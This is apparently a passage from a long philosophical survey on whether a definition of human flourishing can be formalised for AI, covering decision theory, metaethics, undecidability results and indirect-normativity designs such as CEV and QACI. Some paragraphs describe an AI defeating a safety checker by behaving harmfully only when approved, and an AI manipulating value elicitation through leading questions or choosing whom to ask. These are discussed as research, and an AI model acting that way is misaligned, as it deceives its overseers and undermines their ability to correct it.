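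A quantilizer is only as safe as the range of actions it draws from, and its protection weakens with use. After 10,000 such decisions, the chance of at least one disaster could be as high as 63 percent. Drawing from a larger share of the actions lowers the risk but also the benefit, since the AI's choices become more like what people would have done anyway. A quantilizer is also unlikely to find a brilliant plan that no human would have considered.

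The most cautious way to use a standard is to evaluate results with it and leave planning to other methods. Ruan and colleagues suggest that a fall in measured flourishing could be an early warning that an AI system is aiming at the wrong thing. But the warning comes only after some harm, and damage to a good the standard omits produces no warning.

Evaluation can also turn into optimisation without anyone intending it. If a company tests a thousand versions of a model and releases the one with the highest well-being score, it has optimised for that score even though it trained no model on it. The winner may have scored highest because of errors in the test. The company can partly guard against this by checking the winner with a second measure that played no part in the choice, such as interviews with users a year later. But if it then rejects models until one passes the interviews too, it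 is also optimising for the second measure.

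## Can mathematics show that a definition of the good is correct?

People who want an AI's values "grounded mathematically" may want a definition of the good that is precisely stated, free of contradiction, derived from axioms, or shown to describe what is truly good. Mathematicians can state a definition precisely, derive it from axioms, and often prove it consistent. They can't show that it describes what is truly good unless an axiom already makes a claim about what is good.

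Precision alone isn't enough, as Tegmark's definable but undesirable goals show.

To prove that a set of requirements is consistent, a mathematician can produce one thing that meets them all. The area under a curve of pleasure meets all four axioms that Kahneman and colleagues proposed for adding up moments, so those axioms don't contradict each other. Arrhenius proved that his five conditions are inconsistent, because no ranking of populations meets them all. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) cites Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that a consistent formal system containing ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Mathematicians can still prove such a system consistent by using stronger assumptions. A proof within the system wouldn't be a good reason to trust it anyway, because an inconsistent system can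 prove anything, including its own consistency.

### What the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem proves

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is the best test of what axioms can do, because so much work on AI relies on it. Suppose a woman's preferences meet its four conditions, and she likes a life in the city best, a village next and prison least. We can give the city a utility of 1 and prison 0. The village's utility then depends on which gamble between city and prison she likes exactly as much as the village. If that gamble is an 80 percent chance of the city and a 20 percent chance of prison, the village has a utility of 0.8.

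Continuity guarantees that such a gamble exists. Independence lets us substitute it for the village wherever the village is a possible result. An even chance of the village or prison is then as good for her as a 40 percent chance of the city. Every option reduces in this way to a single chance of the best outcome, which is the option's expected utility, and she prefers whichever option has the higher chance.

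All these numbers come from her preferences, whatever they are. An enemy who ranks every option in the opposite order would also have complete, transitive, continuous and independent preferences, and her utility function with a minus sign in front would represent them. So no argument from the four conditions alone can favour her preferences over the enemy's.

The axioms for adding up pleasure have the same limitation. If the meter assigned positive numbers to agony and negative numbers to joy, its readings would still satisfy the axioms, but the total would measure agony. Someone has to know which end of the scale is good before applying the axioms.

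People can also reject an axiom. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices. The first is between £1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of £5 million, an 89 percent chance of £1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 percent chance of £1 million and a 10 percent chance of £5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of £5 million in the second. This violates the independence axiom, because the two choices differ only in what happens with 89 percent probability, and that is the same whichever option you take. It is £1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second.

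The statistician Leonard Savage, whose own theory relied on a similar axiom, first chose this way and then decided he had made a mistake. Allais thought the mistake was in the axiom. The proof shows that nobody can keep both the axiom and these choices, but it doesn't show which to give up. Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, concludes that developers who assume people's values take the form of a utility function have already made a judgement about values, even if they treat it as a modelling choice.

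### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume complained in 1739 that writers on morality move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining how. In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) turn his complaint into the logical rule that an argument for a conclusion about what is right must include at least one premise about what is right. "Few people tell the truth, so lying is ethical" breaks this rule because its only premise is about how people behave.

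A trick lets us derive a conclusion that mentions ethics from a premise that doesn't. From "few people tell the truth", we can validly infer "either not everyone is truthful or deception is ethical". Kim and colleagues answer that the premise doesn't support the part about ethics, since any other claim could replace it and the inference would still be valid.

Mathematics doesn't close Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", because theorems contain no "ought" and adding them to a list of facts doesn't supply one. Anyone who derives an AI's utility function from a description of brains must therefore add a premise, such as "a life is better the more pleasure it contains", and can then prove what follows from it.

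Moore later introduced the term "naturalistic fallacy", which philosophers now use for several different mistakes. PhilPapers lists three: defining moral concepts in non-moral terms, identifying moral properties with natural ones, and inferring an "ought" from an "is". Kim and colleagues use the term for the third, and they argue that "mimetic" value alignment, in which a machine copies what people do, say or prefer, commits it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users, who sent it racist and misogynistic messages, and Microsoft shut it down when it began to reply with similar ones. A robot wheelchair learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians, but only because its designers had put it among considerate ones.

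Developers could close the gap by adding the premise "machines ought to have our values". Kim and colleagues accept that this would make the argument valid, but they reject the premise because most people cheat a little, and machines that copied them would do harm. People also don't want to hold some of the values they observe in others, so they have no reason to want machines to hold those values.

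This is a good reply to anyone who would copy human behaviour wholesale. It is weaker against a narrower premise, such as "an assistant should help its user do what she wants, within the law". A machine can still learn from people despite Hume's gap, but its developers have to explain why these people's choices should guide it on this matter.

Counting opinions also requires a premise, that the most popular option is right. The Moral Machine website has collected more than 30 million answers about whom a self-driving car should save, and one group of researchers used such answers to build a model that treats the option with the most points as the right one. Kim and colleagues object that a majority can be wrong, as when Pennsylvania's constitutional convention voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) likewise argues that a norm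 that arises by itself isn't valid just because it has evolved.

Kim and colleagues would instead base machines' values on principles that Hooker and Kim have written in formal logic. One principle is that you may act for certain reasons only if you can rationally believe that those reasons would still apply if everyone who had them acted the same way. Suppose you steal a watch because you want it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would lock up their watches and you couldn't get away with it, so the theft is wrong.

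Some people hope to derive moral principles from logic alone, using a test that permits an action only if everyone could act the same way. But a thief who relies on other people's honesty doesn't contradict any theorem, so the duty to pass the test is a premise about what is right. The test also only rules out actions. Learning the cello and watching television both pass, so an AI can't use it to judge which of two honest lives is going better.

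### Moore's open question

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that nobody can define "good" in natural terms. Someone who asks "I know he is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?" hasn't understood the word "bachelor". But "I know this is pleasant, but is it good?" seems a reasonable question, and Moore thought it would still be reasonable with any other natural property in place of "pleasant". Likewise, we can always ask whether a life that scores 95 on a quality-of-life standard is really a good one.

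William Frankena replied in 1939 that Moore had assumed what he needed to prove, since anyone who defines "good" as "pleasant" will deny that the question is open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* describes a version of Moore's argument that avoids this problem. According to this version, the best explanation for why the question seems open to people who understand the words is that it really is open.

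But such a question can seem open for other reasons. People follow rules of grammar that they may not recognise when a linguist writes them down, so "it breaks this rule, but is it ungrammatical?" can seem open when it isn't. Defenders of Moore answer that people who agree on all the facts still disagree about morality much more than about grammar. J. L. Mackie thought that moral words claim to describe a special kind of property that doesn't exist. A. J. Ayer thought that to call something good is to express approval of it, and you can know all the facts about something without approving of it. If Mackie or Ayer is right, people can still adopt a definition of the good, but no fact would make it correct.

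Even if Moore is right that "good" can't be defined, an AI might not need a definition. He objected to the claim that goodness and pleasantness are the same property, but someone who agrees with him can still believe that everything pleasant is good. A formula could likewise rank every life correctly without giving the meaning of "good", and the AI would use only the ranking. Moore's argument therefore rules out proving a formula correct by analysing words, but it doesn't show that no correct formula exists.

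### Goodness and water

Many naturalists, who believe that goodness is a natural property, accept that the question seems open but think this proves little. A medieval cook could have understood the word "water" and still wondered whether water was H₂O. Chemists later found by experiment that it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) explains how goodness might likewise be identical with some natural property, even though nobody could discover this from the meaning of "good".

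This reply needs an account of how "good" came to refer to one property rather than another. Richard Boyd proposed that the word refers to whatever property causally regulates our use of it, as H₂O regulates our use of "water". In 1992 Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons answered with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. In a version by the philosopher Daniel Muñoz, pleasure regulates our word "good", while beauty regulates the same-sounding word on another planet. If we say that only pleasure is good and the people there deny it, Boyd's account implies that we and they are talking about different things, yet we seem to really disagree.

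Janice Dowell doubts that this impression is evidence of anything. We know how English works because we speak it, but the language of an imaginary planet might work differently.

But suppose the two planets had to build one AI together. Each could truthfully say, in its own language, that its formula captured what is "good", and they would still have to decide which formula to use. Two planets with different words for water would not have this problem. According to McPherson's *Open question argument* (2015), the most influential defences of Moore rely on this practical side of ethical concepts, which naturalists find hard to explain.

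*Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* defends an Aristotelian reply from Peter Geach, who thought that "good" works like "large". A large mouse is smaller than a small elephant because the standard depends on the noun. Similarly, once you know what knives are for, it makes little sense to ask whether one that cuts cleanly, lasts for years and is safe to hold is a good knife. On this view, what makes a human life good depends on what human beings are, which sounds like something scientists could study. But we can judge knives this way because people make them for a purpose. Biologists can discover which traits are typical of humans, and these include jealousy and cruelty to outsiders, so someone still has to decide which of them belong in a good life.

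Naturalism could also be true without helping anyone write a formula for goodness. Nicholas Sturgeon holds that goodness may be a natural property that we can name only with moral words such as "goodness". An AI's designers need the stronger claim that they can express goodness in non-moral terms.

A formal definition of the good would also have to be tested. Chemists could test the formula for water by splitting water and weighing the hydrogen and oxygen. Suppose one formula defines goodness as pleasure and another defines it as pleasure plus knowledge. Both are compatible with the same brain scans, behaviour and feelings, so it is hard to think of an experiment that would favour one of them.

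### Evidence from feeling

Some hedonists believe they can support their view by observation. The philosopher Neil Sinhababu argues that anyone who attends to pleasure can tell that it is good, just as anyone who attends to the experience of lemon yellow can tell that it is bright. He considers this kind of inner observation fairly reliable. He argues that other moral judgements vary too much between people and cultures for the methods behind them to be reliable, so he thinks pleasure is the only thing whose goodness we have good reason to believe in.

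John Stuart Mill tried something similar in 1861. He wrote that the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. Moore objected that "visible" means "able to be seen", whereas "desirable" means "worth desiring".

Critics of the newer argument suspect that it depends on using "good" in two senses. A bath that feels good is pleasant, but whether anyone has a reason to bring about more pleasant baths may be a separate question. Hedonists have a stronger case with agony, because a man with a kidney stone doesn't seem to need an extra premise to see that his pain is bad.

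A hedonist can observe that his own pain is bad, but not that a stranger's pain counts as much as his, that enough mild headaches could outweigh it, or that nothing besides feeling matters. His formula for how good the world is depends on all three of these further claims. If ordinary moral judgement is too unreliable to show that friendship is valuable, it can hardly show that everyone's pleasure is equally valuable.

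Natural selection could also explain what he observes. Animals that felt injury as something to stop above all else would have survived longer than those that didn't, whether or not pain has any value in itself.

### Values that evolved

Evolution is also why Tegmark doubts that words such as "good" and "happy" have exact definitions. But the evolutionary origin of these concepts doesn't show that they lack them. Our sense of hot and cold also evolved because it kept our ancestors alive, and physicists still found an exact quantity behind it.

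His more specific reason is that evolution gave us a mixture of rules of thumb that worked where our ancestors lived, such as a taste for sweet food and a desire for sex, rather than the single aim of having descendants. Diet drinks and contraceptives now let us satisfy those desires without the calories or children that made them useful. If "happiness" is a common name for the effects of many such rules, there may be no single quantity behind it, just as no biological feature makes a plant a weed. People could still write a formula that gave each effect a weight, but they would be deciding what to count as happiness rather than discovering it.

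Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that nobody can specify a complete utility function, because no computer could evaluate all the combinations of circumstances that affect real decisions. This doesn't follow, because a rule can cover infinitely many cases without anyone listing them, as the rule for adding two numbers does. His observation that people rely on many values they have never put into words is a better objection, since those values would be missing from any formula they write.

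Evolution may also undermine our reasons for holding the values we have. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain this with a story adapted from Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Sharon Street argues that natural selection has affected our values much as the pill affected your belief. Seeing tigers where there were tigers helped our ancestors survive, but it is not obvious how knowing the truth about value would have helped them reproduce.

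If this argument undermines all our values, designers can't avoid the problem by telling the AI to follow whichever moral theory is true, because, as Dale and Saad point out, choosing that instruction is also a value judgement. They regard such sweeping versions of the argument as arguably the least plausible, because it may be more reasonable to reject the argument than to give up nearly everything we believe about value. Street herself concludes that moral facts depend on our attitudes, so it is no coincidence that our values match those facts. But her conclusion is a theory about morality, and evolution might have distorted our judgement of such theories too.

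Narrower arguments could change what a standard values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think evolution undermines selfish values but leaves impartial concern for everyone intact. François Jaquet argues against the belief that humans matter more than other animals. A designer who finds his argument only partly convincing still has some reason to give a hen's pain more weight.

An AI that can change its values might encounter such arguments after its release and adopt worse values. Dale and Saad doubt that developers could keep a capable AI from ever encountering these arguments, and they think training it to accept them all would be dangerous. They would rather an AI's values changed too little than too much, because people may have time to correct old-fashioned values but might not survive disastrous new ones.

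One proposal is a parliament of AIs with different outlooks that can act only when a large share of its members agree. To test this, developers could ask three copies of GPT-4 to vote as a utilitarian, a believer in strict duties and a defender of common sense. They would show the copies invented evidence that evolution alone explains why people think early death is bad. Then, without telling them that the person is imaginary, they would ask whether to kill someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget. One vote against would be enough to stop the killing. However, copies of a single model may make the same mistakes, and a parliament that does nothing could fail to prevent a disaster. No argument can change the aim of an AI that maximises a fixed formula, but this also prevents the AI from improving when a debunking argument is sound.

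### Goals that lose their meaning

A fixed formula can still fail if the world doesn't contain what it refers to. Tegmark imagines an AI told to maximise the number of humans whose souls go to heaven. At first it encourages compassion and churchgoing. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and finds that there are no souls. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an "ontological crisis", in which the AI has replaced its picture of the world and its goal may have no clear meaning in the new one.

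An AI whose formula counts saved souls wouldn't necessarily stop trying to save them if it concluded that souls almost certainly don't exist. Every world without souls scores zero whatever the AI does. If it still gives souls a one-in-a-trillion chance of existing, its expected utility depends entirely on that chance, and it would devote all its efforts to saving souls.

People have been through many such changes. When physicists discovered that a table is mostly empty space, people kept calling tables solid, because "solid" could refer to the forces that stop a cup from falling through. When people learned that there are no witches, they found nothing else for "witch" to refer to, so anyone who aimed to protect the village from witches needed a different aim. "Happiness" could also turn out to refer to something different from what we thought, or to nothing at all.

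According to *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), designers can describe what they care about and let the AI look for whatever matches the description in its learned model of the world. This works while the match is clear. Suppose the AI's old model had only living people, worth 1, and dead people, worth 0. Its new model includes a patient whose heart has stopped but whom doctors might revive. If her condition is 70 percent like life by some measure, the AI could value it at 0.7. A copy of her brain in a computer is harder to score, because someone must first choose which similarities matter. De Blanc thinks designers need a well-defined procedure for such cases.

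*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) proposes that the utility function should change as the AI's model improves and as humanity changes. An AI with such a function might make people easier to please, so the proposal includes an estimate of how much of any gain in value comes from the AI's influence on what people value.

Tegmark believes that only goals expressed in physical quantities, such as energy or entropy, are guaranteed to keep their meaning as an AI learns more. Even those goals may lose their meaning. A physicist in 1890 might have thought that "the number of people alive at the same moment" was exactly defined throughout the universe, but Einstein showed in 1905 that there is no single answer to which distant events happen at the same moment.

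An AI can also change the world so much that a concept no longer fits it. Spizzirri gives the example of consent, which designers might define as a user's explicit approval. If an assistant becomes so close to its users that they approve things they would otherwise have refused, their approval still counts as consent, but the definition no longer separates free agreement from manipulation. He concludes that specifications are dangerous when they stop changing in response to what they govern. A standard that can change would avoid this, but then nobody could prove today what the AI will be aiming at in fifty years.

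### What no program can check

Some researchers argue from the theory of computation that alignment is mathematically impossible. They rely mainly on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 about properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program has it.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AI. An earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), gives an informal proof. Suppose someone has written a perfect checker for whether an AI always behaves acceptably. An opponent can then write an AI that runs a copy of the checker on the AI's own code. The AI does something harmful if the checker approves it and behaves perfectly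 if the checker rejects it. The checker is wrong in either case, so there can't be a perfect one.

Melo and colleagues assume that someone has supplied a "judge", a function that takes an AI's input and output and correctly determines whether the output is acceptable. They prove that nobody could check every AI against such a judge. This doesn't show that the human good has no definition, because the proof assumes a correct judge already exists.

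A definition can also be exact even if no program can apply it in every case. For example, "the set of all programs that eventually stop" is an exact definition, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always decide whether a given program belongs to this set. If the human good were like this, an AI would have to work with approximations even though an exact definition existed.

Rice's theorem concerns methods that must work for every possible program, but developers need to check only the one they have built. They can tell, for example, that a program that prints "hello" and stops will never delete a file. Melo and colleagues therefore recommend building AI systems from parts already proved safe and ensuring that the systems always halt. A network that takes 20 bits of input has only about a million possible inputs, so a computer can try them all, but each extra bit doubles the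 work, and a complete check soon becomes impossible in practice. Melo and colleagues also describe a less computationally demanding method, in which the judge examines each output as the AI produces it and replaces any bad one with a harmless one. An AI agent that runs in a loop may never finish, so they would add a counter that forces it to stop.

Gumbau Mezquita replies that they can guarantee the safety of one fixed system, but not of everything it might become by rewriting itself. He proves that no general method can tell whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change. This is again a result about all possible systems. Developers could let an AI make only changes it has first proved safe, but it would then have to give up some good changes that it can't prove safe. He discusses this option himself and thinks it sacrifices generality or speed.

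*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* concludes from the work of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently powerful AI will be unpredictable. But a system can be unpredictable in some ways and still be reliable in others. Nobody can foresee every move of a strong chess program, yet its programmers can ensure that every move is legal.

Even when the theoretical limits don't apply, practical ones remain. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, collects proofs that checking even simple properties of ordinary neural networks can take an impractical amount of computing. He adds that these results describe the worst case and that particular systems may be much easier to check.

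Supplying the judge is the harder part for a quality-of-life standard. In the simplest example that Melo and colleagues give, a network should produce a number between 0 and 1, and a judge can easily check whether it does. To judge how a proposed housing policy would affect human lives, the judge would need a correct definition of a good life and a forecast of how thousands of people will live for decades.

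## Could the AI be given a procedure that finds the definition?

Nobody has yet written a correct definition of a good life, so some researchers would give the AI a procedure for finding one. This approach is called indirect specification, or, in Bostrom's term, indirect normativity. The result of the procedure defines the AI's values, and the designers never write them down. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives a typical version, in which the AI's values are whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions.

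Designers could write a program *P* and define the AI's utility function as whatever *P* would eventually output. This definition is fully formal even if nobody knows the output, just as "the trillionth prime number" exactly describes a number that hardly anyone could write out. The AI can estimate the output without running *P* to the end, much as an engineer can predict that a bridge will hold without simulating every atom.

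### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred who wants a diamond and decides to ask for box A. The diamond is in box B, so his "volition", meaning what he would choose if he knew the facts, is to take box B. Yudkowsky wants an AI to work out the volition of humanity as a whole.

The AI starts with detailed models of the minds of everyone alive and everything else it knows. It then predicts what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. It has to model how people would influence each other, because few people work out their moral views alone. It also has to determine which of their desires people want it to count. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but wishes he hated nobody, the AI doesn't count his desire to kill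 Steve.

The AI tracks three quantities as it does this. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how far someone's wishes contradict each other, as when a man will complain whether or not he gets a banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. A wish counts for more when many people share it, hold it strongly and aren't muddled about it, so a strong preference among 10 percent of humanity can outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60 percent. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but if the AI rated strength from 0 to 10 and added up the ratings, ten people at strength 8 would outweigh 60 people at strength 1, by 80 to 60.

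He also wanted the AI to need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. That might justify stopping someone from destroying all the cheesecake, but not filling everyone's life with it. Within two days of writing these rules, he decided they mostly described a pleasant society people might choose, and that the starting procedure should contain as few of them as possible.

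The AI tries to predict what code humanity would want it to run. The answer might be a utility function, but it might also be a better version of the same procedure, a constitution, a different AI or nothing at all. If people's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to predict, the AI should shut down safely instead of guessing.

### One person with unlimited time

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) offered a procedure that someone could write out in mathematics. He thought it was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results, though he didn't consider it an adequate way to control an AI.

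The input is a large set of measurements of one person's brain. A search through all possible programs finds the one that best explains them, and this program serves as a mathematical model of the person. The definition then places her in an imaginary environment with a computer of unlimited power and as much time as she likes. She can make herself comfortable, create copies of herself to work with, or recreate other people to consult. Eventually she produces a utility function, and the AI maximises it.

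In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, an online discussion of the proposal, Christiano explains that the simulated person could return something even simpler, a single number that the AI would try to make as high as possible. She could work out what the AI was doing in the real world and set the number accordingly, for example by returning a high number only if the AI replaced itself with a safer system.

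*Question-answer counterfactual interval*, or QACI, is a later design by Tamsin Leake, whose research organisation Orthogonal started in 2023. It does not require a brain scan. A person receives a file containing a question, works for a fixed interval, say a day, and saves an answer in a second file. The designers give the AI both files. Each file is long and unusual enough that it is very unlikely to have arisen twice by chance.

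The AI considers possible mathematical descriptions of the universe, finds the two files in them, and calculates what the answer file would have contained if the question had been different. An answer can be notes for the next interval, so the designers can define a chain of 36,500 imaginary working days, or a century of thought, even though the real person worked for only one day. The chain was originally meant to produce scores for whole worlds. Leake's group later changed it to produce scores for the AI's possible actions, so that a weaker system could also use it, perhaps to write advice for people.

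### Reading values off a brain

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI starts from a complete causal model of the world, including the brains of the adults in it, and assumes unlimited computing power. It doesn't use an imaginary researcher to work out the answer. For each brain, the AI looks for a decision algorithm that matches the brain's causal structure and explains its behaviour concisely, while interpreting the person as reasonable where it can. The algorithm includes higher-order criteria, which people use to decide what to value and how to decide.

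The AI then simulates many ways each person might revise her values by those criteria. It combines the results into one set of values per person, then combines those sets into a social ranking. In Ku's first version, this ranking was only ordinal. A reader asked how the AI would choose between a middling outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst, and Ku agreed that the AI would have to rank gambles as well as outcomes.

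Stuart Armstrong tries to keep more of the mess in people's values. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he describes how an AI might build a utility function for one person at one time. Since behaviour alone can't reveal what people want, as he and Mindermann proved, he looks for preferences in the small mental models people use when they compare two situations. A woman who imagines going to a film with a friend and prefers this to going alone has a "partial preference", which applies only to that comparison. The synthesis has five steps:

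1. Find the partial preferences the person has, or would have if someone asked her a short question that didn't change her state of mind much.
2. Measure how strongly she holds each one, and give less weight to those about situations far outside her experience.
3. Group similar preferences and extend each group to cover every possible situation.
4. Add up the preferences about the world. Combine those about what kind of person to be more cautiously, so that none of them disappears.
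5. Adjust the weights to reflect her preferences about her own preferences.

Suppose a woman gives a promotion a weight of 5 and evenings with her children a weight of 4, but wishes she cared less about status. If that wish lowers the weight of the promotion to 3, the resulting utility function ranks the evenings higher. Armstrong wants the procedure to produce a utility function partly because a utility function is stable. An agent with inconsistent preferences is under pressure to change them, and nobody can be sure what preferences it would end up with.

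### How the designs compare

| Design | What someone must formalise | What it assumes about ethics | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | How minds change as they learn and reflect, and what counts as agreement | Humanity's idealised wishes should decide | No program exists |
| Christiano's simulated person | A model of one brain and an environment for it | One person's long reflection is good enough; outcomes can be scored | No; the search for the brain model needs impractical amounts of computing |
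| MetaEthical.AI | Beliefs, values and higher-order criteria in terms of brain processes | What we should do follows from our own higher-order criteria | Ku has released code, but applying it to real brains would need unlimited computing |
| QACI | Two files, their location in a model of the universe, and a change to one of them | The chosen person's reflection is good enough | No; it is a mathematical specification |
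| Armstrong's synthesis | Mental models, the meaning of their symbols, and rules for combining preferences | A person's present preferences deserve weight even when they are untidy | Not as a whole |

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have trained an AI on any of the five. Coherent extrapolated volition is now mainly a subject of debate. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a reference entry last edited in April 2026, still presents it as a reason not to program our current desires directly into an AI. Ku published the code and an outline in 2019. Judging by its published descriptions, QACI is still only a theory. Christiano went on to help develop training from human feedback, which relies on quick judgements by real people.

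By 2022, Armstrong had turned to the narrower problem of how an AI should extend a concept to cases unlike those it learned from, such as whether a new combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog (AXRP, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, 2022). His synthesis also depends on solving this problem, because concepts like "friend" or "freedom" have to apply in situations nobody has experienced.

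### Is a pointer enough?

Supporters of these designs often argue that an AI needs only a pointer to our values. Any very capable AI will learn a lot about what people want, if only to predict what they will do. Its designers therefore only have to give it a goal that refers to human values, and the AI will work out what those values are. Similarly, people could refer to gold as "the yellow metal that kings put in their crowns" long before anyone knew its atomic number.

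Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives this argument a philosophical basis. It treats rightness as the result of a complicated calculation that our brains perform badly, as someone might miscount the apples on a table. A pill that made her see seven apples wouldn't change how many there were. Similarly, a pill that made murder seem right to her wouldn't make it right, because the calculation starts from the mind she has now. Identifying rightness with the result of this calculation requires a premise about what is right, as Hume would point out.

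The pointer can also guide an AI that is still uncertain about the result. Suppose a dam would flood a village. The AI can guess that people would object without simulating a century of moral philosophy. If it thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the final utility function would value the flooding at −100 and a 10 percent chance that it would value it at 50, the expected value is −85, so the AI doesn't build the dam.

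But a capable AI won't correct a pointer that is slightly wrong, just as it won't correct any other fixed formula. If the brain scan in Christiano's design led to a model of a person without compassion, the AI might work out exactly what that person would choose and maximise it. With a pointer, designers have to prove that it refers to the right thing instead of describing human values themselves, and a mistake in the pointer can do as much harm as leaving a value out of the description.

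A correct pointer can still be useless. A participant in *Formalizing value extrapolation* imagines replacing the brain measurements with a cryptographic hash of them, a short code that is easy to compute from the data but practically impossible to reverse. The definition would still pick out the same person, because a search through all possible data would in principle recover the same measurements. But an AI that couldn't reverse the hash would learn nothing about her from the definition. Christiano hopes that an AI could also learn what the definition refers to by watching people or asking them questions. That may well work, but then the AI's good behaviour depends on how it interprets evidence from outside the formal definition.

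The AI might also do harm before it knows the answer. Someone else in the discussion worried that an AI might turn the world into computers to calculate the output more precisely. The reasoning in the dam example offers some protection, since the AI should already expect people to dislike this. But if its early estimates are poor, it could harm people before it corrects them.

### Choices in the set-up

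A procedure can't start until someone has decided whose minds to include. Yudkowsky would include everyone alive and let them decide later whether to admit chimpanzees. Christiano and Leake need only one person, which simplifies the mathematics but makes it very important who that person is. Someone who behaves well in ordinary society may change when she learns that her conclusions will govern everyone else. She may not foresee this change, just as an idealistic young revolutionary might not have foreseen what he would do with absolute power.

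Designers also have to distinguish between learning and damage when a person's values change. Arbital mentions that a superintelligence might find a pattern of spinning pixels that changes what a person values without giving her any reason to change. That clearly isn't reflection, but a moving speech, a religious conversion or a month of loneliness is harder to classify. Ku defines a distortion as any change in a person's values that doesn't come from applying her own higher-order criteria. The pixels count as a distortion under this definition, but the AI must still simulate the person in some circumstances, and a quiet monastery or a noisy family home will influence the result. Ku would average over many simulations, but someone still has to choose which circumstances to include.

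Someone must also choose what form the answer takes. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post, criticises Christiano for assuming consequentialism, the view that an action's rightness depends only on its results. It suggests that people may choose this view because it is the easiest to teach to a computer. If the simulated person must answer with a utility function, but concludes that some promises bind us whatever the results, she has to translate that conclusion into a score for outcomes. She could score whole histories and give a low score to those with broken promises. But an AI that maximised this score might break one promise to prevent two others from being broken, which she thinks it shouldn't do.

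In *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart*, the questioner prefers Christiano's design to Ku's because it takes fewer positions on the nature of ethics. This is an advantage if one of Ku's positions is false. But Christiano's design depends more on the simulated person, who has to answer the questions that Ku tries to answer in advance.

Yudkowsky accepts that his design isn't neutral, and writes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He thinks programmers should make that decision without giving themselves any special advantage. His design does this better than a fixed list of goods, because people can later change what the programmers got wrong. But they can make those changes only through the procedure the programmers chose, so if it misidentifies people's wishes, it could also misidentify their wish to correct that error.

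### Where reflection leads

The result may depend on the order in which people encounter facts and arguments. Suppose a man first reads about the suffering of farm animals and comes to care about all creatures that feel. He may then dismiss an argument that only beings who can make agreements have moral rights. If he had read that argument first, he might have found it convincing and given less weight to the animals' suffering. In both cases he has read the same material and made no obvious mistake.

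Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, explains how an AI that learns its values by asking questions could choose whom to ask, wait until people were tired, or use leading questions to get answers that are easy to satisfy. His later synthesis therefore uses only short questions and aims to leave the AI no incentive to influence the answers. In Christiano's design, the safeguard is that the simulated person needn't receive any messages from the AI. But she may decide to simulate that AI while she works, and would then have to protect herself from it.

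Participants in *Formalizing value extrapolation* suggest that isolation might make her resentful or drive her mad, or that she might use her unlimited computer to enjoy herself and never finish. She might also create an attractive companion and gradually lose interest in the task. Christiano replies that she could build a pleasant place to work and a community to work with, though he grants that her values might change for other reasons. For example, he says he would change his mind about how much people in hypothetical situations matter if he discovered that he existed only in one.

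The more time people have to reflect, the further they can drift. A woman might extend her concern from people to dogs, then to hens and insects, and finally to bacteria. Each step seems to remove an arbitrary distinction, but by the end she would let a village die to save the bacteria in a pond. She may have discovered something the rest of us have missed, or a series of plausible steps may have led her away from everything she cared about. If the AI's rule is to follow her reflection to the end, the rule gives it no way to distinguish these cases.

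This is partly why Armstrong doesn't aim for reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's values and her views about those values all fit together. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he points out that this state is easy to reach with very simple values, since someone who cares about nothing has no conflicts to resolve. He also worries that if many different people end up with the same simple values, the process has thrown away most of what made them different. He would rather leave some conflicts between values unresolved than lose something valuable.

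Armstrong acknowledges that stopping early leaves gaps. Suppose voters elect a leader who then begins to rule like a dictator. People have views about resisting tyrants and about respecting elections, but many have never considered a case that involves both. Their present preferences don't determine an answer, so the AI has to extend them somehow. Armstrong advises against moving quickly into futures where many of our moral categories would no longer clearly apply. An AI that follows this advice may pass up some excellent futures just because they are unfamiliar.

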